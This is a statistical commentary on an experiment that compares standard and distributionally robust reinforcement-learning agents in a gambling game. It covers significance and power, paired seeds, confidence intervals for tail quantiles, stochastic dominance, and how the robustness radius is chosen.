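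Another option is to use extra runs where they are most informative. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* mentions an earlier scheme for estimating the probability of a large loss, which gives some scenarios more inner runs than others. In the gambling game, an experimenter could retrain the standard agent on the samples from its ten worst games. If the scores stayed low, that would suggest that the samples were the cause. But the new scores should not replace the old ones in the overall mean. The worst games of a hundred probably had bad luck in training as well, so their scores would tend to improve with retraining, and replacing them would bias the standard agent's mean upward.

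### The difference in means when M is 5

With a penalty factor of 5, the standard agent averages 0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.063, and the robust agent averages 0.047 with a standard deviation of 0.018. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the standard deviation, which measures how much independent runs differ, from the confidence interval, which measures the uncertainty in their mean. A reader who mistakes the standard deviations here for uncertainty in the means could easily conclude that the two agents are indistinguishable. Running 10,000 games would leave the standard agent's standard deviation near 0.063 but cut the standard error of its mean from 0.0063 to 0.00063.

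The tests below are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. If the two sets of games are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.063^2+0.018^2}{100}} \approx 0.0066$$

The robust agent's lead of 0.015 is about 2.3 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.002 to 0.028. If the two methods were equally good on average, about 2% of such experiments would produce a difference at least this large in either direction. This is moderate evidence that the robust agent is better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

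The result is weaker than it looks because Lu and colleagues compared four settings of the robust agent with the same standard agent, and this setting had the highest mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for multiple comparisons in such cases. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. The difference here does not exceed 2.5 standard errors, the threshold for four comparisons.

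The evidence for the other two penalty factors is stronger. When M is 10, the robust agent leads by 0.040, or 3.6 standard errors. When M is 1, the standard agent leads by only 0.010, but this is 5.4 standard errors because both agents' scores vary little. The pattern across the three penalty factors is more convincing than the result at 5 alone.

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size. At the usual 5% level, the number of games per agent needed for 80% power is

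$$G = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.063^2+0.018^2)}{0.015^2} \approx 150$$

If the true difference is 0.015, an experiment with 100 games would detect it only about 63% of the time. Anyone planning a replication should probably allow for a smaller difference, because estimates that have just passed a significance test tend to be too high, for much the same reason that an optimised policy performs worse than expected. A true difference of 0.010 would require almost 340 games.

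Both agents play the same number of games, but splitting the games unevenly would be more efficient. The standard agent contributes 92% of the variance of the difference, so extra games reduce that variance more when the standard agent plays them. Dividing the games in proportion to the agents' standard deviations would give the standard agent about 78% of them. The experiment would then reach 80% power with about 230 games in total, instead of 300.

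### Giving both agents the same samples

The calculation so far assumes that the two agents' scores are independent. One could instead give both agents the same five samples in each game, subtract one score from the other, and average the 100 differences. The effect of a draw that hurts both agents would then largely cancel out. Lu and colleagues use the same five seeds for every agent in their stock-market experiment, but they do not say whether the two agents share samples in the gambling game.

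Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows how pairing changes the standard error. If ρ is the correlation between the two agents' scores in the same game, the standard error of the difference after G games is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{standard}}+\sigma^2_{\text{robust}}-2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{standard}}\,\sigma_{\text{robust}}}{G}}$$

where the two σ are the standard deviations of the agents' scores.

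A positive correlation makes the comparison more precise, and a negative one makes it less precise. The mean difference is 0.015 either way. Putting the published standard deviations into the formula gives:

| Correlation between the agents' scores | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors | Games per agent for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0074 | 2.0 | 190 |
| 0 | 0.0066 | 2.3 | 150 |
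| 0.5 | 0.0056 | 2.7 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 0.0047 | 3.2 | 80 |

Pairing can help far more than this in other settings. Sharma used 22 shared seeds in an economic simulator to compare two government policies, one of which included a basic income. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of wealth inequality, by 0.039. The paired confidence interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027, whereas an analysis that ignored the pairing gave −0.097 to 0.018, which could not rule out an increase.

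Testing both agents on the same draws helps less in the gambling game because the standard agent's results vary much more than the robust agent's. On some draws the standard agent loses heavily while the robust agent loses little, so the difference between their losses is still large. Even a perfect correlation between their results would reduce the standard error of the difference by only 31%, whereas a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 68% when the two standard deviations are equal.

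The correlation may also be modest, because agents that share samples can still differ through randomness in training. If half of each agent's variance came from training, and that randomness was independent between the agents, the correlation could not exceed 0.5. Sharma suggests that the high correlations in the economic simulator arose because a given seed led both versions of the government to broadly similar tax policies. A standard and a robust agent that start from the same random weights are less likely to end up alike, because every update moves the robust agent's network toward a worst-case value instead of the ordinary one.

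The correlation between the two agents' scores could even be negative. When the reference is about right, the standard agent plays well and the robust agent may pass too often. When the reference is too narrow, the standard agent bets too much, while the robust agent's caution may bring it close to the right policy. A mix of these two kinds of draw would lower the correlation, while draws with a badly wrong mean would raise it by hurting both agents. Only the 100 pairs of scores could show which effect is stronger. If the agents did share their samples and the correlation was below about −0.7, the difference at M = 5 would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

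Pairing cannot be combined with the uneven division of games described above, because paired agents must play equal numbers. At these standard deviations, pairing needs fewer games in total only if the correlation is above about 0.45. However, unlike two separate sets of games, pairing also shows which draws favour which agent.

Experimenters can also pair the test environments. Corazza and colleagues tested every trained agent on the same 50 evaluation seeds so that differences in results would reflect the policies rather than luck in the test. Pairing would do no harm in the gambling game, but it would help very little because averaging a million rewards already removes almost all of that luck.

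### How many games are enough

By the standards of reinforcement learning, 100 repetitions is a lot. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten for computing experiments in general, calls thirty comfortable, and recommends substantially more for estimating extreme outcomes. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten for *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, after measuring how precision improves with the number of training runs. They trained several methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. On average, half the width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and slowly after that.

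On the same measure, the standard agent in the gambling game is at 39% after 100 games, about the same as the benchmark's agents after three repetitions. The robust agent is at 7.5%. Precision depends on the spread of the scores as well as the number of repetitions. The benchmark's repetitions vary only the training run and keep the environments fixed, whereas the gambling game also redraws the data used to build each agent's model.

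Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book on language-model training, shows how the number of seeds needed depends on the spread between their results. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a gain of 5 points with 80% power takes about 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. The robust agent's lead at M = 5 is even smaller relative to the spread, at about a third of the two agents' typical standard deviation, which explains the 150 games. Verma adds that reducing the spread can be more efficient than adding seeds. In one of the book's own comparisons, a variant with a third of the standard deviation cut the requirement from 56 seeds to about 7. Reducing luck in training could help in the same way in the gambling game, but the part of the spread that comes from the samples has to stay because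 it is part of what is being studied.

With few repetitions, results can also look more certain than they are. On two tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found narrower confidence intervals with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to agree. The standard agent in the gambling game would be prone to this problem. Its low average comes from a minority of very bad games, and an experiment with five games would miss the worst tenth of outcomes 59% of the time. The agent would then look both better and more consistent than it is. Even under a normal approximation, which ignores this skew, the standard agent would have a higher average than the robust agent in about 30% of five-game experiments.

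Skewed scores are less of a problem for the test of means with 100 games, but they are a reason to check it with a bootstrap. The experimenter draws 100 games at random from the 100 played, with repeats allowed, recalculates the difference in means, and does this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. The experimenter resamples whole games, or pairs of scores if the agents shared their samples, because resampling individual rewards would repeat the pseudoreplication mistake.

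Krishnamachari also recommends rank tests, which use the order of the scores but not their size, as the default for data that are not normally distributed, but they would be a poor choice here. The standard agent does better than the robust agent in a typical game and worse on average, so a rank test could favour the standard agent even with unlimited data. The test would give little weight to how much money an agent loses in its worst games, and limiting those losses is the main reason for training a robust agent.

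## Reporting the results by quantile

With a penalty factor of 5, the standard agent's median score is 0.062, but a minority of very bad games pulls its mean down to 0.032. Lu and colleagues report the minimum, the maximum and three quantiles of each agent's 100 scores alongside the mean, which shows where the robust agent scores higher than the standard one and where it scores lower. The intervals and tail averages below are calculated from these published figures and do not appear in the paper.

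### Quantiles over games and over steps

The u-quantile of a random quantity is the smallest value x for which the chance of an outcome at or below x is at least u. An agent's 5% quantile is roughly the score it fails to beat in one game out of twenty, and its 50% quantile is its median score.

Rewards also vary from step to step within a game, but a quantile over steps means something different. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish internal from parametric uncertainty. Internal uncertainty is the variation in reward when one policy is run repeatedly in a single known world. Parametric uncertainty comes from not knowing the world's probabilities. One can see it by drawing many possible worlds and comparing the policy's average return in each.

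A quantile over steps reflects internal uncertainty, and it can make a good bet look bad. Suppose the current number is 0.1 and the agent bets that the next one will be higher. Under the true distribution, with a penalty factor of 5, this bet gains about 0.19 on average, but it loses about 14% of the time, and its 5% quantile is about −0.28 (calculated from the rules of the game). An agent trained to raise that quantile would pass and miss one of the better opportunities in the game.

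The 5% quantile over the 100 test environments of a single trained agent would add little to the mean, because each environment's result averages 10,000 rewards and the results therefore lie close together. Only a quantile over games shows how an agent performs when its five samples represent the true distribution poorly. That quantile also reflects luck in training, which cannot be separated from luck in the samples using the published scores.

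### Where the scores cross

These are the two agents' scores on the true distribution, with a radius of 0.1 for the robust agent:

| | Minimum | 5% quantile | 10% quantile | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (DQN) | −0.199 | −0.110 | −0.073 | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| Robust agent (RDQN) | −0.021 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.072 |

Lu and colleagues expected robustness to make both very bad and very good outcomes rarer. The bad outcomes do improve a great deal. At the 5% quantile, the robust agent earns 0.125 more per step than the standard one, a gap larger than the benchmark policy's own earnings per step. But the robust agent does worse in ordinary games, and almost as well in the best ones. The medians differ by 0.013 and the maxima by only 0.001.

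One agent has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its score is at least as high at every quantile and higher at some. Equivalently, if F is the probability of a score at or below x, then

$$F_A(x) \le F_B(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

with strict inequality somewhere. Anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one would then choose agent A, whatever their attitude to risk. Here the two sets of quantiles cross somewhere between 10% and 50%, so neither agent dominates in this sense. An evaluator who wants the better result in a typical game would choose the standard agent, and one who fears a bad game would choose the robust agent.

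Two sets of training runs can have nearly the same mean even when the worst runs in one set are clearly worse than those in the other. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Lehmann and Paromau (2025) trained image classifiers hundreds of times, varying one source of randomness at a time. In one experiment the seed controlled the search for training settings, and in another it controlled random alterations of the training images. The mean accuracies were 0.874 and 0.872, but the confidence intervals for the 10% quantile were 0.870 to 0.873 and 0.860 to 0.868, so unlucky runs were noticeably worse in the second experiment.

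### How precisely 100 games locate the 5% quantile

Only about five of the 100 games lie below the 5% quantile, so the estimate depends on very few scores. An exact method gives a confidence interval for the quantile without any assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

Call an agent's true 5% quantile q. Each game has a 5% chance of scoring below q, so the number of scores below q in 100 independent games follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a success probability of 0.05. The lowest score lies above q only if no game falls below it, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The tenth-lowest score lies below q only if ten or more games do, which has probability 2.8%. In all other cases q lies between the two scores:

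$$P\left(X_{(1)} \le q \le X_{(10)}\right) = \sum_{k=1}^{9}\binom{100}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{100-k} \approx 0.966$$

where X₍₁₎ is the lowest score and X₍₁₀₎ the tenth-lowest.

This derivation treats the scores as continuous, but an agent that passes at every step scores exactly 0, so several games could have the same score. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) proves that even with ties, the interval contains the true quantile with at least the binomial probability.

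The published table nearly gives this interval. Its minimum is the lowest score, and its 10% quantile is either the tenth-lowest score or, if the software interpolates as Python and R do by default, a value between the tenth-lowest and the eleventh-lowest. The confidence level is therefore between 96.6% and 98.3%. The interval runs from −0.199 to −0.073 for the standard agent and from −0.021 to 0.028 for the robust agent.

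The two intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that the robust agent has the higher 5% quantile. *Confidence Statements for Ordering Quantiles* (2012) measures this evidence by multiplying binomial probabilities. The standard agent's quantile is at most −0.073 with 97.2% confidence, and the robust agent's is at least −0.021 with 99.4% confidence. If the two sets of games are independent, both statements hold with 96.6% confidence. Adding the two error probabilities is valid under any dependence and gives almost the same result, so sharing samples between the agents would make almost no difference.

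That figure is a minimum because the table reports only some quantiles. If the standard agent's fifteenth-lowest score was also below −0.021, for example, the confidence would rise to 99.4%. Anyone repeating the experiment could settle such questions by publishing all 100 scores, or at least the lowest twenty.

Smaller experiments often have too few runs to produce an interval. Lehmann and Paromau list the minimum number of runs for a two-sided interval of this kind. At 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 runs for the 5% quantile and 299 for the 1% quantile, compared with six for the median. With 100 games, there is a 37% chance that every score lies above the true 1% quantile, so the standard agent's minimum of −0.199 is not a reliable estimate of that quantile.

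The bootstrap works well for the difference in means but is a poor substitute in the tail. Lehmann and Paromau point out that its intervals cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest observed values, and that resampled quantiles are unstable. They also test a version that extrapolates past the lowest score, using the gap between the two lowest scores. In the gambling game, the estimate of how bad unseen games could be would then depend on two unlucky games.

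### A band for the whole distribution

One could instead draw a confidence band around the entire distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest gap between the observed distribution F̂ and the true one:

$$P\left(\sup_x \left|\hat F(x)-F(x)\right| > c\right) \le 2e^{-2nc^2}$$

With n = 100 and 95% confidence, c is 0.136, so the true probability of a score at or below x is within 13.6 percentage points of the observed share for all x at once.

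*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues) shows how to derive bounds on many quantities from a single confidence band for the distribution of scores. The lowest possible 5% quantile, for example, comes from the distribution in the band that puts as much probability as possible on low scores. Because all the bounds come from the same band, they hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, even if the experimenter chooses which ones to report after seeing the data.

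This band is far too wide for a 5% tail. It allows for 13.6% of games scoring below the lowest observed score, so it sets no lower limit on the 5% quantile. The only lower limit comes from the rules, under which no average reward can be below −5. The band's upper limit is the nineteenth-lowest score, but the binomial interval gives a tighter one, the tenth-lowest. It would take at least 738 games for the band to set a lower limit from the data.

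The band does much better in the middle of the distribution. It places the true median between the 37th and 64th scores, compared with the 40th and 61st for a binomial interval. The published table omits all four scores, so readers cannot check whether the standard agent's lead at the median is more than chance.

### The worst game and the worst five

The minimum is the least stable number in the table, even though it looks like the natural figure for a worst case. In 95% of experiments with 100 games, the lowest score falls between the true 0.03% quantile and the true 3.6% quantile. A second set of 100 games would be as likely to contain a lower minimum as not. Playing more games can also lower the minimum but never raise it, so comparing the minimum of 100 games with the minimum of 1,000 would be unfair to the agent that played more.

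The 5% quantile is more stable but does not reflect how bad the games below it are. If the standard agent had scored −2 in its worst game instead of −0.199, its 5% quantile would still be −0.110. The average of the worst 5% of scores, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, would fall by 0.36, because with 100 games it is the mean of the five lowest scores.

Lu and colleagues do not report this average, but their table gives bounds on it. The standard agent's lowest score is −0.199 and its next four are at most −0.110, so the mean of the five lies between −0.199 and −0.128. By the same reasoning, the robust agent's mean lies between −0.021 and 0.008. The robust agent's mean over its five lowest scores is therefore higher by at least 0.107 per step, which is more than three times the standard agent's overall mean.

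However, a tail average is not easy to estimate. The minimum, which is unstable, has a fifth of the weight in this one, and the DKW band again gives no lower limit above −5. The average is best reported with the 5% quantile and that quantile's interval.

### Second-order dominance

Tail averages also offer a way to compare agents whose quantiles cross. One agent has second-order stochastic dominance over another if the average of its worst games is at least as high for every share u of games, from the very worst to all of them:

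$$\int_0^u Q_A(t)\,dt \;\ge\; \int_0^u Q_B(t)\,dt \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here Q(t) is an agent's t-quantile, and the inequality must again be strict somewhere. Every evaluator who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk, meaning they prefer a guaranteed score to a gamble with the same mean, would then choose A. This condition is weaker than first-order dominance because a lead in the low-scoring games can offset a deficit in the high-scoring ones.

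The robust agent passes this test on the 100 scores for each agent. A running total of its lead, starting from the worst games, grows until the quantiles cross, then shrinks, and ends at the difference in means, which is 0.015 in the robust agent's favour. If the quantiles cross only once, the total can never be negative. They could cross again between the columns of the table, but the total stays positive throughout even with the least favourable scores that the columns and the means allow.

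We can be less sure that the same holds for all possible games. Second-order dominance requires the robust agent's true mean to be at least as high as the standard agent's. The evidence for this is a lead of 2.3 standard errors, without correcting for the four settings that Lu and colleagues tried. The tail evidence is stronger, but it cannot show that the robust agent meets this requirement.

### Never betting and playing nearly perfectly

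For comparison, an agent that never bets scores 0 in every game, so all its quantiles are 0. The benchmark policy, built with full knowledge of the true distribution, earns about 0.073.

The standard agent's median is 85% of the benchmark, and its best game matches the benchmark, so five samples are often enough for nearly perfect play. The robust agent's median is lower, at 67%, but its mean is higher, at 64% compared with 44% for the standard agent.

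Never betting beats the standard agent at both the 5% and the 10% quantile, so in at least one game out of ten the standard agent would have done better not to bet. The whole interval for its 5% quantile lies below zero, so the loss at that quantile is unlikely to be due to chance in the 100 games.

An improvement in the tail is therefore not enough to recommend a robust method, because a method that always abstains would improve the tail too. The robust agent does better than abstaining in most games, and its observed 5% quantile is positive (0.015), but the interval for that quantile includes zero. The agent also lost money in at least one game and at most five, so an evaluator who cared only about the worst possible game would choose never to bet.

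Another check is whether the robust agent simply bets less often. An agent that followed the standard agent's policy on a random half of the steps, and passed on the rest, would roughly halve every score, giving a 5% quantile of about −0.055 and a median of about 0.031. The robust agent scores well above both. Skipping bets at random can shrink a loss but cannot turn it into a gain, so the robust agent must be choosing different bets.

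### The same agents on the reference distribution

When the experimenters tested the agents on the reference distribution, the results were very different:

| | Mean | Minimum | 5% quantile | 10% quantile | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (DQN) | 0.077 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.155 |
| Robust agent (RDQN) | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.147 |

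The standard agent does better than the robust agent in every column, including the tail. The robust agent's scores also vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.037 against 0.029. Robust training protects against errors in the model rather than making results steadier in general, and an agent tested on the same model it was trained on encounters no such errors.

Both means fall when the agents move to the true distribution, by 0.045 for the standard agent and 0.011 for the robust one. Each fall is the sum of two parts, measured against the benchmark of 0.073, which is what the best play could earn on the true distribution. The first part is the agent's score on its own model minus the benchmark. The second is the benchmark minus the agent's score on the true distribution, which is the reward it loses by not playing optimally there.

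| | Score on the model minus benchmark | Benchmark minus true score | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Robust agent | −0.015 | 0.026 | 0.011 |

Nearly all of the standard agent's fall is reward lost through bad decisions, because the reward available in its models was on average only slightly higher than in the true world. The robust agent's small fall makes it look better than it is. It loses 0.026 per step in the true world, but its fall shows less than half of this because it started from a low score.

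The falls at particular quantiles are harder to interpret. The robust agent's 5% quantile rises from 0.007 on the reference to 0.015 on the true distribution. The two tails probably contain different games, so the rise does not mean that errors in the model helped the agent. A low score on the reference can mean that the fitted distribution offers few profitable bets, while a low score on the true distribution usually means that the samples were misleading.

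A very high score on the reference can be a bad sign. The standard agent's best score there is 0.155, more than twice what the benchmark policy earns in the true world. In that game the model greatly overstated the possible earnings, as it did after the clustered draw, and the agent that scored highest on its own model could well be among those that lost money in the true world.

### Differences between quantiles and between games

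The difference between two agents' mean scores equals the mean of their per-game differences, but the same is not generally true of quantiles. Suppose that in three games the standard agent scores −0.10, 0.06 and 0.07, and the robust agent, on the same samples, scores 0.05, 0.04 and −0.02. The robust agent's minimum score is 0.08 higher than the standard agent's, but the per-game differences are 0.15, −0.02 and −0.09, and their minimum is −0.09.

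The difference between the agents' 5% quantiles compares each agent's bad games, which may not be the same games. This comparison is useful to a developer choosing a training method before collecting data. The 5% quantile of the differences in score describes the games in which the robust agent does worst relative to the standard agent given the same samples. To estimate it, an experimenter would have to give both agents the same samples and keep the scores in pairs. Readers cannot work out this quantile, or how often each agent wins, from the published table.

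The difference between quantiles is simpler, but it also needs its own interval. Schultzberg and Ankargren (2022), in *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles*, warn that the binomial argument does not extend to this difference, because subtracting one ordered score from another does not produce an ordered score. A crude solution is to combine the ends of the two separate intervals. This puts the robust agent's advantage at the 5% quantile between 0.052 and 0.227, with at least 93% confidence; the observed advantage is 0.125. Because the interval is wide but entirely above zero, the evidence that caution helps in the tail is much stronger than the estimate of how much it helps.

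Schultzberg and Ankargren developed a less wasteful method for product experiments at Spotify, where a change might matter only to the users who suffer the most buffering. The method draws a rank from a binomial distribution for each group, finds the observation with that rank, and subtracts one group's observation from the other's. Repeating this many times gives an interval for the difference and takes little computation. The method would work for the two agents if they played separate games and all 100 scores were available, but it uses only observed scores, so it could not account for games worse than any yet played.

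### Training for a quantile

If the 5% quantile matters so much, an agent could be trained to maximise it. Delage and Mannor proposed this in 2010 under the name of the percentile criterion. The agent starts from a posterior over possible worlds and looks for the policy with the highest return that it can promise with a chosen level of confidence:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{y}\;\left\{\,y \;:\; \Pr_{P\sim\text{posterior}}\left[\rho(\pi,P)\ge y\right]\ge 1-\eta\,\right\}$$

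Here ρ(π, P) is the expected return of policy π in world P, and η is the probability that the guarantee fails. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) note in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that η = 0 gives the worst case and η = 0.5 the median. People usually choose a small value such as 0.05. The finance industry calls this kind of quantile "value at risk", although it normally applies the term to internal uncertainty.

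The percentile criterion takes its quantile over all the true distributions that might have produced a fixed set of five samples, whereas the gambling game's table fixes the true distribution at Beta(1.2, 2) and takes its quantile over repeated draws of the samples. A method could therefore meet its guarantee for 95% of the distributions that are likely under its prior and still do badly on this one. Testing that guarantee would require drawing a new true distribution for every game.

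Maximising the percentile criterion exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known for the general problem. Delage and Mannor offered an approximation for problems with finitely many states. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that the loss from using it is at most a constant times 1/√(ηN), where N is the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair. With η at 0.05, this factor is 0.2 for 500 observations but 2 for five, so the bound gives little assurance with a dataset as small as the gambling game's.

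Robust training is another approximation. Behzadian and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity set contains the true world with probability 1 − η, then with at least that probability the robust agent's return in the true world is no lower than its worst-case return over the set. This lower bound may be far too low. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) argue in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the usual sets are often unnecessarily large, which makes agents too cautious.

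The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Behzadian and colleagues give an example with one uncertain step and three outcomes. Two have a reward of 0.25, and the third, with a probability of about 4%, has a reward of −1. At 80% confidence, a set of the standard shape gives a guaranteed return of only −0.06. A set with about the same volume, but half as wide in the direction that affects the reward, gives 0.16. The exact answer, calculated from their posterior, is about 0.15, so reshaping the set removes almost all of the error, and the small difference that remains probably comes from using random draws. Lobo and colleagues' algorithm avoids building a set and instead takes the quantile directly, one state and action at a time, over worlds drawn from the posterior.

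The robust agent in the gambling game has no such guarantee. Its radius of 0.1 does not correspond to any stated probability. In about a third of games, the mean of the five samples is off by more than 0.1, which is enough to put the true distribution outside the set. The agent's 5% quantile is still far better than the standard agent's. A set that contains the true distribution guarantees a minimum return, but an agent can benefit from caution even when its set does not contain it.

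Setting η to zero does not help either. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that under the usual prior for finite problems, the posterior never rules out any transition probabilities, so the worst case is the worst possible world. In 2012, Chen and Bowling proposed a compromise that is also easier to compute. Their method draws N worlds from the posterior, finds the k in which the policy does worst, and maximises the average return over those k. With k = 5 and N = 100, this approximates the average of the worst 5%. With k = N it reduces to ordinary training on the posterior, and with k = 1 it comes close to training for the worst case.

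## Choosing the radius

Every comparison so far has used a robust agent with a radius of 0.1. With a penalty factor of 5, Lu and colleagues also trained robust agents at 0.05 and 0.2. They trained one more at 0.1 with a larger value of δ, a parameter that controls how smooth the worst-case distribution has to be. These are the scores on the true distribution:

| Agent | Radius ε | δ | Mean | Median | 10% quantile | 5% quantile | Minimum | Standard deviation |
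|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 0.032 | 0.062 | −0.073 | −0.110 | −0.199 | 0.063 |
| Robust | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.051 | −0.047 | −0.076 | −0.105 | 0.046 |
| Robust | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.015 | −0.021 | 0.018 |
| Robust | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.055 | −0.010 | −0.034 | −0.076 | 0.034 |
| Robust | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

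(The standard errors, coverage rates and worst cases below are calculations from this table and the rules of the game, and do not appear in the paper.)

At a radius of 0.05, the robust agent's mean is no better than the standard agent's. The robust agent does better in bad games, but its median is 0.011 lower, and the two effects roughly cancel. Raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 barely lowers the median and adds 0.091 at the 5% quantile. Raising it again to 0.2 halves the median and lowers the mean to 0.027.

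The mean at a radius of 0.1 is 3.2 standard errors above the mean at 0.05 and 8 above the mean at 0.2, so the peak is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only three radii tested, the best value could easily be 0.08 or 0.13.

Lu and colleagues write that the 5% and 10% quantiles improve as ε increases, but this is true only up to 0.1. At 0.2 both quantiles are lower than at 0.1, and only the minimum keeps rising. This is probably because a more cautious agent passes more often, which pulls its scores toward zero, the score for never betting. That pull raises a low quantile while it is negative and lowers it once it is positive.

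The best radius depends on which measure the evaluator cares about most. The standard agent has the highest median, the robust agent with radius 0.1 has the highest mean and the highest 5% and 10% quantiles, and the robust agent with radius 0.2 has the best result in its worst game.

### The effect of δ

The Sinkhorn distance adds a second term to the transport cost:

$$W_\delta(P_1,P_2)=\inf_{\kappa\in\Pi(P_1,P_2)}\left\{\int \lVert x-y\rVert\,d\kappa(x,y)+\delta\,H(\kappa\mid P_1\otimes\nu)\right\}$$

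Here H is the relative entropy, which is large when the transport plan κ concentrates probability on a few points instead of spreading it out. The distribution ν is a prior for where the probability may go, and in the gambling game it is uniform between 0 and 1. When δ is close to zero, the Sinkhorn distance nearly equals the Wasserstein distance.

When δ is larger, the entropy term uses up more of the radius. Lu and colleagues derive the smallest radius at which the ambiguity set is not empty. With a uniform prior it is roughly δ ln(1/(2δ)), which is 0.0009 for δ = 0.0001 and 0.039 for δ = 0.01. A radius of 0.1 can therefore shift the mean of a distribution by at most about 0.086 at the larger δ, compared with almost 0.1 at the smaller δ (ignoring the edges of the interval).

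This could explain much of the fourth row of the table. Its mean, standard deviation, minimum and low quantiles all lie between those of the agents at 0.05 and 0.1, as expected with a somewhat smaller radius. Lu and colleagues attribute the result to the uniform prior, which does not match the true distribution, and this may also contribute. A fairer test of δ would raise ε along with it, as they do in a later experiment with five stocks. In any case, the difference of 0.006 between the two means at ε = 0.1 is only 1.6 standard errors.

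### How often the set contains the truth

In the gambling game, it would be a mistake to choose a radius large enough that the ambiguity set nearly always contains the true distribution.

The distance between the reference and the true initial distribution is at least the difference between their means, and the reference mean has a standard error of 0.106. By a normal approximation, the reference mean is within 0.05 of the true mean in 36% of games, within 0.1 in 66% and within 0.2 in 94%. A set with one of these radii will contain the true distribution less often than the matching percentage, because errors in shape also count toward the distance. For example, a reference with the right mean but a concentration of 25.6 is at least 0.12 from the true distribution, so a set of radius 0.1 around it would not contain the true distribution.

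The radius with the best mean score gives an uncertainty set that contains the true distribution in at most two thirds of games. The radius whose set may contain it in 94% of games does worse on every measure except the minimum score and the standard deviation, which is slightly smaller.

One reason is that caution can lead to the right action even when the set does not contain the truth, as long as the radius is large enough to change the decision. In the two-door example, with a reference probability of 0.6 for the left door and a certain reward of 0.55 for passing, any radius above 0.05 makes the robust agent pass. If the true probability is 0.3, passing is correct, even though a radius of 0.06 gives a set that reaches down only to 0.54.

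The other reason is that the agent also pays for caution in games where its model is good. Suppose the reference is exactly right, M is 5 and the current number is 0.1. Betting up gains 0.19 on average. The worst distribution in the set moves the lowest outcomes down to zero, where each one loses 0.5:

| Radius | Worst-case average reward for betting up at 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 |
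| 0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.2 | −0.31 |

An agent that considered only the next reward would take this bet at a radius of 0.05 but pass at 0.1, even with a perfect model. At a radius of 1, the set contains every distribution on the interval, including the true one, and no bet has a positive worst case. The agent therefore never bets, so it is guaranteed not to lose money in any game, but it also never earns any.

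The trained agents are probably less cautious than these worst cases suggest. In the exact objective, the whole transport budget can go to the outcomes where it does the most damage. Lu and colleagues' algorithm instead solves for the worst case separately for each sampled next state, which in effect gives every outcome its own budget. They show that this generally makes the values that the network learns to predict too high, though they found the bias small relative to the penalty for robustness in their stock-market experiment. A radius that works well with this algorithm could be too large for one that solves the robust objective exactly.

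### Choosing with hindsight

Lu and colleagues knew that 0.1 was the best radius because they had the scores on the true distribution. Someone with a real problem and five observations has only the reference distribution. Scores on the reference can't be used to choose the radius, because the standard agent is trained to maximise them and a user who relied on them would always choose a radius of zero. They can be misleading even when comparing only robust agents. In the stock-market experiment, the setting with the highest Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) in the simulator had the lowest on the real index.

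The robust agent's lead of 0.015 in the mean comes from a best-case comparison, which uses the best radius for each method and so shows what the method could achieve with a perfect choice. A deployable comparison sets the radius using only what a user would know. A user who picked one of the three radii at random (with δ at 0.0001) would average 0.035, which is only 0.003 above the standard agent and well within what chance could produce.

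The robust agent's advantage in bad games depends much less on choosing the radius in hindsight. At all three radii, it beats the standard agent on the minimum, the 5% quantile and the 10% quantile. A user who knew only that the radius should be between 0.05 and 0.2 could still expect better results in bad games, but not a higher average.

Picking the highest of several noisy means also overstates the score of the chosen radius, but the effect is small here because the standard error at radius 0.1 is only 0.0018. The main difficulty is that the user lacks the information needed to choose a radius.

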